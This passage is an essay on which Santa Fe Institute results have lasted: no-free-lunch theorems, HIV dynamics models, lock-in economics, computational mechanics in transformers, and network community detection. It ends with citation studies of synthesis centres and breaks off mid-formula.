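The Santa Fe Institute's most durable results are narrower than the claims that made it famous. They include a theorem about search methods, three equations for HIV and a procedure for finding groups in networks. None was offered as a unified theory, and people outside the institute use all of them. The institute deserves much more credit for some than for others, depending on where the researchers worked, who paid them and how much of the work they had done before they arrived.

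### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s engineers were applying general-purpose search methods, such as John Holland's genetic algorithms, to many kinds of design and scheduling problems. Typically a researcher invented a variant, tested it on a few problems and reported that it beat its rivals. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that if one method does better than another on some problems, it must do worse on all the others combined, by the same total amount.

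In their setting there is a finite set of options, and a problem f gives each option a score. A search method learns a score only by checking that option. It picks each new option on the basis of what it has found so far, and the count leaves out repeat checks. After m checks it has an ordered list of scores, d. The first theorem is that for any two methods a₁ and a₂

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

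where P is the probability of obtaining the list d and the sum runs over every possible problem f. Any measure of success that depends only on the list, such as the best score found so far, therefore has the same average for both methods.

A problem with three boxes is small enough to work by hand. Each box is empty (0) or holds a prize (1), so there are 2³ = 8 possible problems. A searcher may open two boxes. The "sweep" method opens the left box and then the middle one. The "jump" method also opens the left box first, then opens the middle box if the left one held a prize and the right box if it didn't.

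| Left, middle, right | Sweep finds | Jump finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both methods find at least one prize in six of the eight problems, and each of the four possible lists appears twice in each column. Jump does better on the second row and worse on the third. No cleverer rule would help, because whatever the first box contains, the second box opened holds a prize in exactly half of the remaining problems.

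If neighbouring boxes tend to be alike, so that the patterns 0 1 0 and 1 0 1 never occur, jump succeeds in five of the six remaining problems and sweep in four. Jump does better because an empty left box is now a reason to avoid the middle one, and jump skips the middle in that case.

Wolpert and Macready accepted that no engineer faces all conceivable problems with equal probability. But they argued that the existence of a pattern in the problems does not justify any particular method, because somebody has to know the pattern and build it into the search. They thought researchers had done this over decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, without writing the pattern down.

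Other people's summaries are often more dramatic. In *No Free Lunch*, their introduction to the paper in the institute's anthology, Strauss and Balasubramanian write that showing a new method to be best on a test set proves it worse, on average, on all other problems. That is correct, but the vast majority of those problems have no pattern, and nobody is likely to want to solve them.

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that the theorem holds for a collection of equally likely problems only if shuffling the scores of any problem in it always produces a problem that is also in the collection. With three boxes there are 255 possible collections, and only 15 of them qualify. Igel and Toussaint then showed that the share of collections that qualify shrinks towards zero as the problems get bigger.

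Recent critics also attack the theorem's relevance rather than its proof. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) argues that it does not apply to problems whose options vary continuously, such as the angle of a wing, because no class of continuous functions can meet its assumptions. Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out that any search on a digital computer automatically meets their condition of finite sets, which weakens this objection. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that the theorem can be a poor guide even on finite, discrete machines. This objection is more serious because it concerns the setting for which Wolpert and Macready proved the theorem.

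Today the theorem is mainly used to justify algorithm selection, in which a program measures features of a problem and then picks a method from a list. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) starts from it. So does *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026), a study of methods for designing buildings, which takes the theorem to mean that researchers must design their comparisons carefully. Some of these citations are surely a formality, since researchers would compare several methods anyway. But the theorem has made it hard to claim in print that one method is best for everything.

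The institute has a strong claim to this result. Both authors worked at an IBM laboratory in California by the time the paper appeared, but Macready had been at the Santa Fe Institute, which supported the research together with a company called TXN. The two had circulated an earlier version as an institute working paper in 1995. However, Wolpert had already proved similar theorems about machine learning, and the pair chose the name partly to point out the similarity.

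### HIV in a state of balance

HIV takes about ten years to lead to AIDS, and for most of that time the amount of virus in a patient's blood barely changes. The level would stay this steady if the body made and destroyed virus at equal rates, even very fast ones, but many researchers took it to mean that the virus was multiplying slowly.

Alan Perelson, a theoretical biologist at Los Alamos, had the mathematics to tell the two apart. The simplest version of his model, as Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, give it, has three equations:

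dT/dt = λ − d·T − β·V·T

dI/dt = β·V·T − δ·I

dV/dt = p·I − c·V

T is the number of healthy cells that the virus can infect, mostly CD4 white blood cells. I is the number of infected cells, and V is the amount of free virus. The body makes healthy cells at a rate λ (lambda). They die at a rate d, and the virus infects them at a rate β (beta). Each infected cell produces p virus particles a day and dies at a rate δ (delta). The body clears virus particles at a rate c.

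When the level of virus, V, is steady, dV/dt is zero, so production p·I equals clearance c·V. A blood test measures V, but the same V can result from a small p·I and a small c or from a large p·I and a large c. Stopping production and timing how fast V falls can distinguish the two cases. In the early 1990s drug companies were testing protease inhibitors, which make infected cells release virions that cannot infect anything. According to *HIV infection*, a page by the New England Complex Systems Institute, Perelson suggested to the AIDS researcher David Ho that he measure the response over time.

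Ho, Neumann and colleagues (1995), in *Rapid Turnover of Plasma Virions and CD4 Lymphocytes in HIV-1 Infection*, reported results for twenty patients who took one of these drugs. The amount of virus in the blood fell steeply in every patient, halving every 2.1 days on average. From this rate, Ho and colleagues calculated that the body had been making at least 0.68 billion virions a day. The figure was a minimum because the rate of decline depended on both the clearance of virions and the death of the cells that produced them. George Shaw's group in Alabama reported a half-life of about two days in the same issue of *Nature*.

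To separate the two rates, Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 Dynamics In Vivo*, analysed more detailed measurements from five patients. For the first hours after a protease inhibitor takes effect, the existing infectious virions go on infecting new cells and the infected cells go on producing, so the level hardly moves. It then falls at a speed that depends mostly on how fast infected cells die. Fitting the whole curve gives both c and δ. Later measurements changed the numbers but not the picture:

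| Quantity | 1996 estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of a virion in the blood | 0.24 days (about 6 hours) | about 45 minutes |
| Lifespan of an infected cell | 2.2 days | about 1 day after it starts producing virus |
| Virions made per day | 10.3 billion | roughly 8 times as many |

The body produced 10.3 billion virions a day with a lifespan of 0.3 days each, so about 10.3 × 0.3 ≈ 3 billion were present at any moment, and the body replaced them all about three times a day. Perelson and colleagues estimated that a new generation of virus arose every 2.6 days, or about 1,400 generations in ten years.

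These numbers explain why a single drug soon fails. Perelson and Ribeiro cite estimates that the virus infects about 100 million cells a day and makes about 3 copying errors per 100,000 letters of its genetic code, two-thirds of them substitutions of one letter for another. Each letter has three possible substitutes, so one particular substitution happens about

10⁸ × (2 × 10⁻⁵ / 3) ≈ 700

times a day. If it happens to protect the virus against a drug, the patient almost certainly carries resistant virus before the first pill. Two particular substitutions in the same copying step would occur about once in seven months, and three about once in 90,000 years. The real odds are worse than that for the patient, since a virus that already has one of the changes can pick up the next, but the reasoning helped persuade doctors to give three or more drugs at once.

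The best test of the 1996 estimates used a different method. Doctors removed plasma, and the virus in it, from four patients at a known rate. This small extra drain should lower the virus level noticeably if the body clears virus slowly, but hardly at all if it clears virus fast. The level hardly changed, and the virus's half-life came out at between 28 and 110 minutes. Although the method was independent, Perelson and Ho took part in both studies.

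One extrapolation about HIV failed. The amount of virus falls steeply in the first week or two of treatment and then more slowly, and modellers calculated from the slower phase that three to four years of fully effective drugs might eliminate the cells responsible. Some people hoped this would mean a cure. More sensitive tests then revealed a third phase, with a half-life of 39 weeks in one study and 69 in another. HIV also persists in resting cells that might last for sixty years, so patients have to keep taking the drugs.

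It is also unclear why the model reproduces the rise, peak and fall of the virus in a new infection, since it has no term for a changing immune response. When experimenters removed one type of immune cell from infected monkeys, the virus rose tenfold or far more, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model contains the right causes. Polyakov and Chernikova (2026), in *Mathematical Modelling of Within-Host HIV Dynamics with Cytotoxic Immune Response*, add immune cells and dormant infected cells to the classical equations, but they have not yet fitted the new model to patient data.

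Clinical researchers use the model routinely. *Bispecific 10E8.4/iMab broadly neutralizing antibody in people with or without HIV-1*, the report of an early trial, uses a version of the decay formula to interpret the virus levels of three participants. *Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, Efficacy and Drug Resistance Selection of Injectable Long‐Acting Lenacapavir* relies on established HIV dynamics to estimate the strength of a drug that prevents infection. *The decay of HIV under anti-retroviral therapy is biphasic*, a study of mice with human immune cells, calls the model "standard and well-tested". Researchers have also applied it to other viruses. *Interpreting antiviral effects* describes a model of hepatitis C treatment, fitted to early trials of telaprevir, that correctly predicted the cure rates in later ones. The 1996 article, *HIV-1 dynamics in vivo* by Perelson, Neumann and colleagues,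 has 3,042 citations in the Scopus database, according to a university's record of the paper. By the first two tests of durability, the model is the best result with any connection to Santa Fe.

The third test is harder to pass. The Santa Fe Institute lists Alan Perelson as an external professor, but he has worked at Los Alamos since 1974. His fellow modeller Avidan Neumann gave the Santa Fe Institute as his address in 1995, and the institute issued both papers in its working paper series. But the 1995 acknowledgements list funding from Abbott Laboratories, two private foundations, the National Institutes of Health and Los Alamos, not from the institute. The US Energy Department's catalogue entry for *HIV-1 dynamics in vivo* names Los Alamos, Ho's research centre in New York and Abbott, but not the Santa Fe Institute.

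As Anderson wrote in 1992, the institute shared an interest in immunology with Los Alamos. The institute probably gave Perelson colleagues to talk to and helped to support Neumann. But the work depended on a new drug, a clinic with patients and a theorist who had spent twenty years on the immune system, and none of these came from the institute.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

W. Brian Arthur's best-known idea also began elsewhere. Textbook economics mostly assumes diminishing returns, meaning each additional unit brings less benefit than the last. Under these conditions, an industry tends to settle at one predictable balance. Arthur studied increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. A video format, for example, becomes more attractive as its users increase because shops stock more films for it.

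The simplest model is an urn that starts with one red and one white ball, which stand for the first buyers of two rival formats. Each new buyer adds a ball for the format he chooses. Under a proportional rule, he copies one earlier buyer picked at random. Under a majority rule, he picks three earlier buyers at random, possibly the same one more than once, and chooses the format most of them chose. If x is the share of red balls, he chooses red with probability x under the first rule and 3x² − 2x³ under the second.

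| Red and white balls so far | Chance of red, proportional rule | Chance of red, majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The next three buyers all choose the same colour as the first with a probability of 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40 under the proportional rule and 0.56 under the majority rule. In the long run, the red share can settle at any value between 0 and 1 under the proportional rule. After 100 buyers, every possible number of red choices from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and each later purchase moves the share by less than one percentage point. Under the majority rule, the share ends near 0 or near 1, an outcome called lock-in. The winning format may be the worse one, and an observer who knew everything about both formats could not have predicted the winner.

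Arthur worked out the general theory with two Soviet mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. He circulated his paper on competing technologies from there in 1983, the year before the Santa Fe Institute was founded. After several rejections, the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. If an interdisciplinary institute deserves credit for the idea, it is the Austrian one, but Santa Fe gave Arthur colleagues who liked the idea and a programme, funded by Citicorp, in which to develop it.

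Mainstream economists had two objections. The first was that increasing returns were not a new idea. When a magazine article in 1998 credited Arthur with bringing them to a hostile profession, Paul Krugman replied that economists had studied them for a century, and that he and others had rebuilt the theory of international trade on them in the late 1970s. Krugman was defending his own work, but he was right about the dates. Arthur's distinctive contribution was his work on the role of chance over time, not increasing returns as such.

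The other objection was that proven cases of harmful lock-in are rare. Such a case requires that a better choice was known at the time and that switching would have been worth the cost. The favourite example was the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived even though August Dvorak's layout was faster to type on. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined the old typing tests and found that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from a poorly documented wartime study that Dvorak was probably involved in. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage. They also asked why a superior product would stay locked out when its owner could profit by paying people to switch.

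An experiment supports the weaker claim, that early luck affects who wins. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let about 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the titles. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds" in which they could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In those worlds the hits were bigger, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. This roughly matches Arthur's urn model with differences in quality added. Watts had been a postdoctoral fellow at Santa Fe, so the test was not entirely independent of the institute.

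### From a bar in Santa Fe to the central banks

Arthur's second line of research does belong to the institute. He called it complexity economics, which studies how people keep adapting to an outcome they jointly create, without assuming that the outcome settles down. In his El Farol problem (1994), named after a bar in Santa Fe, a hundred people decide each week whether to go to the bar, without consulting each other. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than sixty turn up. Any forecasting method that everybody uses will be wrong, because they all go if it predicts a small crowd and all stay home if it predicts a big one.

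Arthur gave each simulated person several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had each person follow whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance never settled, but it averaged about sixty. Game theorists were not very impressed, because attendance would also average about sixty, with typical swings of about five either way, if each person simply went with a probability of about 0.6. Still, Arthur's version explains how people might reach that average without anyone working out the probability.

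In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, in Switzerland, reduced the El Farol problem to the "minority game", in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides and the smaller side wins. The game became a standard exercise in the physics of markets, and physicists solved it exactly with methods from the theory of disordered magnets. Neither man had a post at Santa Fe, so El Farol is a clear case of outside use, though mostly by physicists rather than the economists Arthur hoped to convince.

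The artificial stock market has fared worse. Its design inspired many later artificial markets, but its most famous finding failed an independent test. Bubbles had appeared when the 25 traders, each with a hundred rules, revised their rules about every 250 rounds, but not when they did so every 1,000. In 2006 the German economist Norman Ehrentreich found that the program's random mutations added conditions to the trading rules more often than they removed them. This flaw produced much of the traders' apparent interest in price trends. After he corrected it, the traders learned to behave as standard theory predicts at both rates of revision.

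Another product of the programme was a tournament for trading programs, organized by Richard Palmer and John Rust. Programs bought and sold in a double auction, where buyers raise their bids while sellers lower their asking prices. The winner, by the economist Todd Kaplan, was among the simplest. It made no offers until a bid and an asking price were close together, then took the deal. Researchers on automated trading still use Kaplan's strategy as a benchmark for new programs.

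Mainstream economists generally complain about agent-based models that people can depart from perfect rationality in countless ways, so a modeller who can choose among them can get almost any result. The models also have many parameters and often little data to set them. Even so, the Bank of England published an agent-based model of the British housing market in 2016, co-written by Doyne Farmer, a long-time associate of the institute, and the Bank of Canada published one of the whole Canadian economy in 2022. Central banks run these models alongside their conventional ones.

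### Computational mechanics

James Crutchfield's theory describes how much of a process's past one must remember to predict its future as well as possible. The theory groups all possible pasts into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give exactly the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. An ideal forecaster needs to remember only which causal state the past leads to.

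Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, and its 1s always come in pairs. Between pairs, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to print a 0 or begin a new pair. After the string 0 1 1 0 1, the next symbol must be a 1, but a 0 and a 1 are equally likely after 0 1 1 0 1 1. The odds for the next symbol depend only on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, so there are just two causal states, "between pairs" and "inside a pair". Yet even the last thousand symbols are not always enough to identify the state, because if they are all 1s, there is no way to tell where the pairs begin.

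The machine spends two-thirds of its time between pairs and one-third inside one. The memory needed for prediction, which Crutchfield calls statistical complexity, is the average information in the causal state:

C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

A fair coin scores zero on this measure because past tosses do not help predict future ones. A machine that always prints 1 also scores zero. The measure fits the intuition that complex things lie between order and randomness, but it does not imply that nature favors that region.

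Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the theory in 1989, when both were at Berkeley. In 2001 Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield, then at the Santa Fe Institute, proved that causal states predict a process's future as well as its whole past does, that no smaller memory can do so, and that no other memory of the same size can either. Outsiders have used the theory to describe disorder in crystals and the firing of nerve cells. In 2012 Mile Gu and colleagues, mostly in Singapore, proved that a quantum device can often simulate a process with less memory than the causal states require, and physicists in Australia later confirmed this in an experiment with light. The 2001 result is a theorem, so it needs no replication, and after ten years it had users outside its authors' circle, though not many.

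The theory found a new use in research on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. An observer who does not know the machine's state can still hold probabilities about it and revise them with each symbol. For the machine that prints paired 1s, they go like this:

| Symbols seen | Chance that the machine is between pairs | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
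| none | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 1 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each set of probabilities is a belief state. With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and plotting the beliefs from all possible histories can give an intricate pattern. The theory predicts the exact pattern for any process whose hidden workings are known.

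In 2024 Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen, Paul Riechers and two others, several of them employed by small alignment organizations, looked for such a pattern inside a neural network. They used a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal, and trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol the process would produce. The network received only the symbols. At each position it represents what it has read as a list of 64 numbers. The researchers found a linear map, which can only stretch, rotate, flatten or shift, from those 64 numbers to the triangle, and the mapped points formed the fractal. The fractal was absent before training and became sharper as training went on.

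A second process tested whether the network keeps only what it needs to predict the next symbol. Some of the process's belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these states differently, although the information was spread over several layers rather than contained in the last one. So a network trained to predict one symbol ahead had also stored information about later symbols.

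In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Riechers, Daniel Filan and Shai worked out how a single transformer layer produces the pattern. An ideal observer updates beliefs one symbol at a time, but a transformer layer combines all earlier symbols at once, so it can only perform a constrained version of the update. From that constraint they predicted the distorted shapes in the first layer and how much weight the network would put on each earlier symbol. Later layers correct some of the distortion. Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai then chose processes that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can describe, but that have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory. Both transformers and an older kind of network learned the compact description, although they ran on ordinary computers.

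The 2026 study by Shai, Riechers and others addresses the concern that the idea cannot work for anything as rich as language. If data come from five independent sources with three hidden states each, the combined system has 3⁵ = 243 states, and a full belief about it takes 242 numbers to represent. A network that treats the sources separately needs only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers learned the separate representation, and early in training they tended to use it even when the sources were not quite independent and it reduced their accuracy somewhat.

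The evidence is good for small networks and artificial data. It is much weaker for real language models because nobody knows the process that generates human text, so there is no correct pattern to compare with. A linear map can also reveal information that a network contains but doesn't use, though the 2025 analysis of the layer's workings makes that less likely here. Shai and Riechers co-wrote all four papers, and the oldest is two years old, so it is too early to call the transformer work durable.

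The Santa Fe Institute has a fair claim to the middle part of the history of computational mechanics. Crutchfield began the theory at Berkeley, proved its main theorems with Shalizi in Santa Fe, and later taught it at the University of California at Davis, where Riechers was his doctoral student. The theory had few users for two decades and survived because Crutchfield kept training people in it, mostly at universities.

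### Communities in networks, and an argument about ancestors

In 2002 Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman published a method for finding communities, groups of people or things with many connections among themselves and few to the outside. Earlier methods looked for the strongest ties and built groups around them. Girvan and Newman looked for the ties between groups and cut them:

1. Find the shortest path between every pair of members of the network.
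2. Count how many of these paths use each connection.
3. Remove the connection with the highest count.
4. Count again, since the paths have changed, and repeat.

In a network of two trios of friends, everyone within a trio knows each other, and a single friendship links one member of each trio. All nine shortest paths from one trio to the other use that friendship. No other friendship carries more than four, so the method removes the linking one first, which separates the trios. Girvan and Newman tested the method on a karate club of 34 people that split in two after a quarrel while an anthropologist was studying it. The method placed all but one member on the side they actually joined.

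The method was too slow for networks with more than a few thousand members, and faster ones have replaced it in most research. Many of those maximize modularity, a score that Newman and Girvan introduced soon afterwards. Modularity compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected if people formed the same number of ties at random. Outside the institute, Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthelemy proved in 2007 that maximizing modularity can miss small groups in large networks, and others showed that even random networks can score highly. Researchers still use the score widely, with corrections, and the standard software packages for network analysis include the original method. Both authors listed the Santa Fe Institute as an address, along with Cornell for Girvan and Michigan for Newman, who had just left his post in Santa Fe. The institute can claim more credit for this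 method and the no-free-lunch theorems than for the other results.

The network scientist Petter Holme, writing about the institute's anthology *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, says he would prefer not to call network science complexity science, though he accepts that the field's boundaries are a social convention. He objects that many of the papers in the anthology did not start the research that led to today's complexity science, and he thinks some are foundational for quite different subjects. He acknowledges that the editors included only journal articles, which rules out important books.

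Holme lists five papers that he thinks the editors should have included. One is by Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who discovered the pecking order as a schoolboy watching hens in his summer holidays. Another is Jay Forrester's 1958 article on simulating industry, which led to the environmental study *The Limits to Growth*. A third, by Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings, compared real social networks with random ones in 1938, more than sixty years before modularity, which is based on the same idea.

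His objection is a good reason not to read the anthology as a record of intellectual descent. Its editors chose the papers afterwards, and an institute that collects the classics of many fields can easily look as if its work grew out of them. The objection is much weaker against particular results. If the no-free-lunch paper is foundational for optimization and not for complexity science, outsiders are using it, as the first test of durability requires.

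### Agent-based models

An agent-based model is a computer program in which many agents, such as animals, cells or shoppers, follow rules and affect one another, and the researcher watches what the whole population does. The artificial stock market is one example. The Santa Fe Institute did not invent agent-based modelling, though it is the method people most often associate with the institute. Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, trace it to the cellular automata of John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam in the 1940s and to Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods around 1970. Ecologists developed their own version independently. Santa Fe contributed mainly by promoting the method and building tools for it, above all Swarm, a free software package that Christopher Langton's group wrote there in the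 mid-1990s and that later packages imitated.

Agent-based modelling has spread widely. Pugh and colleagues found 22,936 articles from 1993 to 2025 that mention it. The institute's founders also hoped that common tools would help ideas pass from one field to another. Agent-based models should be an easy case, because the mathematics is much the same whether the agents are wolves or tumour cells.

Pugh and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles by subject and checked samples by hand. They then looked at who cited whom within biology. They shuffled the subject labels a thousand times among articles from the same year to see what chance would produce.

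| Field | Citations that stay in the field | Expected by chance | Authors who also publish in another of the three fields | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 83% | 58–65% | 12% | 64–69% |
| Epidemiology | 81% | 12–16% | 21% | 89–93% |
| Cancer research | 69% | 2–5% | 28% | 97–100% |

Ecologists wrote half of the biological articles, so most of their citations would stay within the field anyway, which makes ecology's high figure less striking than that of cancer research, where the share is at least twelve times what chance would give. Of the 2,195 authors with two or more articles in these fields since 2010, 91% published in only one of them. Ecologists mostly write "individual-based model", while researchers in the other fields mostly write "agent-based model", so a search for one term can miss literature that uses the other.

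Chance is a very low standard, since researchers do not cite articles at random, and Pugh and colleagues had no other method to compare with. They also did not measure whether the separation does any harm, and a cancer researcher may need little from a model of wolves. But the figures are evidence against the hope that a shared method is enough to bring fields together, since researchers in each field adopted the tool, wrote their own software for it and went on reading their own journals.

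## Citation studies of institutes that run on visitors

A citation study can cover all of an institute's papers, including the ordinary ones. Very few are about the Santa Fe Institute. The larger studies cover institutes in physics, ecology and evolutionary biology where, as at Santa Fe, visitors do much of the research.

### Which subjects Santa Fe draws on and which it influences

*Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (Shin, Soen and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of the Santa Fe Institute's citations from 1988 to 2008. The paper presents a tool that draws such diagrams for any author, journal or institution from a database of 176 million papers, and the institute is one of its five examples. Petal-shaped lines connect the institute to the subjects with which it exchanges the most citations. A thick blue petal means the institute's papers often cite a subject, and a thick red one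 means papers on that subject often cite the institute.

The unit is a single citation from one paper to another. If only some of a paper's authors gave the institute as their address, the institute gets the same share of the credit, so 100 citations to a paper with one Santa Fe author out of four count as 25. The colour at the end of each petal depends on the balance between the two directions:

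balance = (citations to the subject − citations from it) / (citations in both directions)

Suppose that the institute's papers cited ecology 300 times and ecologists cited the institute's papers 200 times. The balance is (300 − 200)/(300 + 200) = 0.2, so the institute drew slightly more on ecology than ecologists drew on its work. If the institute's papers cited another subject 100 times and researchers in that subject cited them 400 times, the balance would be −0.6.

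Shin and colleagues found that ecology and genetics influenced the institute most, and that the institute mainly influenced parts of computer science such as artificial intelligence and machine learning. The subjects ranged from botany to social psychology, and none dominated. The pattern was much the same when they added the years up to 2018, though the exchange with biology and computing had grown the most. They caution that part of the growth may reflect the rising number of papers in those subjects.

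The diagram is consistent with the institute carrying ideas from biology to computer science, as John Holland did when he turned natural selection into a search method. But it would look the same if the institute's ecologists cited other ecologists, its computer scientists wrote papers that other computer scientists cited, and the two groups never spoke. A handful of papers could also produce much of the pattern, since computer scientists make heavy use of the no-free-lunch theorems and of Girvan and Newman's method for finding communities in networks.

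The method has other gaps. The database covers book chapters less well than Google Scholar does, and the institute published much of its early research in conference volumes. The count also leaves out visitors who list only a home university and includes external professors who list the institute out of habit. Shin and colleagues tested their method by asking researchers whether their own diagrams looked right, but they had no such test for institutions. They also didn't compare Santa Fe with any other institute or with what chance would produce, as Pugh and colleagues did for agent-based models. The diagram is fair evidence that people in several fields use the institute's papers, but it doesn't show much more.

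### Kinney's impact index

Philip Anderson named the theoretical physics institute in Santa Barbara, California, now the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), as one of the models for Santa Fe's programmes. KITP also depends on visitors, who come for conferences and long workshops. In *National scientific facilities and their science impact on nonbiomedical research*, Anne Kinney of NASA (2007) compared American research institutions using a measure intended to be fair to both large and small ones. KITP had the highest score.

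She started from the h index, the largest number h such that h of an institution's papers have at least h citations each. If five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations, h is 4. A large institution has a higher h simply because it publishes more. Two earlier researchers had found that in large collections h grows roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of papers, N, so Kinney divided by that:

impact index = h / N^0.4

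Twice as many papers of the same quality would raise h by a factor of 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32 and leave the index unchanged. KITP had 972 papers and an h of 103, which gives

103 / 972^0.4 ≈ 103 / 15.7 ≈ 6.56.

| Institution | Papers | h | Impact index |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITP | 972 | 103 | 6.56 |
| Astronomy department, Berkeley | 1,241 | 109 | 6.30 |
| Harvard (without biomedicine) | 11,165 | 256 | 6.15 |
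| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 11,776 | 163 | 3.83 |

The index corrects for size but not for subject. Kinney calculated it for whole disciplines in American universities, at 5.14 for astronomy, 4.01 for physics and 2.33 for mathematics. An average astronomy department would therefore score higher than a very good mathematics department. KITP serves mainly physics, including astrophysics, where papers attract many citations, but its score is still well above the average for either physics or astronomy.

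Kinney wrote that it was not appropriate to compare single-discipline institutes with much broader institutions. KITP made that comparison in its newsletter the next spring, placing itself ahead of Harvard and concluding that it did better than any other non-biomedical research facility in the United States "and, therefore, probably the world". The scores also cover different periods, since KITP's is for the 1990s and Harvard's starts in 1980.

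The Santa Fe Institute is not in any of Kinney's tables. She compared universities, NASA centres, national laboratories and a few facilities funded by the National Science Foundation. She also removed papers on biomedicine and social science, which would have excluded a good part of Santa Fe's work.

The finding relevant to Santa Fe is that an institute of visitors can produce heavily cited papers. But Kinney noted that many of the authors had other home institutions, so the same paper can raise the scores of both KITP and a visitor's university. Berkeley's astronomy department, with an ordinary permanent faculty, came a close second, so an institution doesn't need visitors to score this well. The index cannot show whether the physicists who went to Santa Barbara wrote better papers there than they would have at home.

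### Working groups at the ecology centre

The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) in Santa Barbara organizes visits differently. It opened in 1995 as the first synthesis centre, with money from the NSF and the state of California. Ecologists had collected a great deal of data, but it was scattered among researchers who, according to NCEAS's *Our History*, were often protective of it. The centre offered them a place to combine it, and more than twenty other centres have copied the design.

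Hackett, Leahey and colleagues (2021), in *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*, describe how a working group runs:

1. A scientist writes a short proposal with a research question and a list of 6 to 20 members, who may come from any country and may include officials or conservation managers.
2. A science advisory board reviews the competing proposals and chooses among them.
3. The group meets at the centre for several days at a time, on several occasions over two or three years.
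4. Between meetings the members work on the project from home and stay in touch.

The centre pays for the meetings, and its staff help with data and computing. The sociologists who watched the groups saw young scientists speak to senior ones as equals. Members also criticized each other's ideas as soon as they heard them, which the sociologists called "peer review on the fly". Groups moved quickly between proposing ideas and attacking them.

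Some groups had large effects outside science. *Synthesis Centers as Critical Research Infrastructure*, by Baron, Specht and colleagues, describes one that gathered evidence in the 1990s on how marine reserves, areas where nobody may fish, affect fish stocks. This evidence contributed to a network of protected areas around California's Channel Islands. Another group, Costanza and others, wrote a 1997 paper on the monetary value of the world's ecosystems that has nearly 16,000 citations.

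Hampton and Parker (2011), in *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis*, studied what made the ecology centre's groups productive. They found that meeting in person increased the number of papers a group published. Groups that included a resident scientist from the centre also published more, as did groups with members from many institutions, even though having members from many institutions usually makes a collaboration less productive.

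All three findings suit people who run such centres, and Hampton and Parker later joined Baron and colleagues in calling for long-term public funding of them. The finding about meetings is also hard to interpret. Meeting more often may help a group finish its papers, but a group that is going well also has more reason to meet again than one that has quarrelled or run out of ideas. Residents may likewise have joined the groups that looked most promising. If residents do make visitors more productive, Gell-Mann was right to worry about who would remain at Santa Fe after the visitors left.

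Participants also seem to have collaborated more in later years. The number of co-authors on their papers grew more than six times as fast as in a random sample of papers from ecological journals, according to Baron and colleagues. But scientists who agree to spend a week working with a dozen others presumably like collaborating more than the average ecologist does.

### More citations, but not from mixing distant topics

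In the most thorough study of synthesis centres, Hackett and colleagues examined whether the centres' papers combined more varied ideas than other papers and whether this won them more citations. They compared 1,526 papers published between 1997 and 2013 from NCEAS and the National Evolutionary Synthesis Center (NESCent) in Durham, North Carolina, with about 397,000 papers from leading journals in ecology, evolution and related subjects and from general journals such as *Nature*.

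A program sorted the words in the titles, abstracts and keywords into 152 usable topics and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic. Hackett and colleagues then looked at three aspects of diversity. Variety is the number of topics in a paper. Evenness is how equally the paper divides its words among them, from 0 to 1. Disparity is how far apart the topics are, close to 0 for topics that usually occur together and close to 1 for topics that hardly ever do. One of their measures combines all three:

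diversity = sum, over all pairs of different topics, of d × p₁ × p₂

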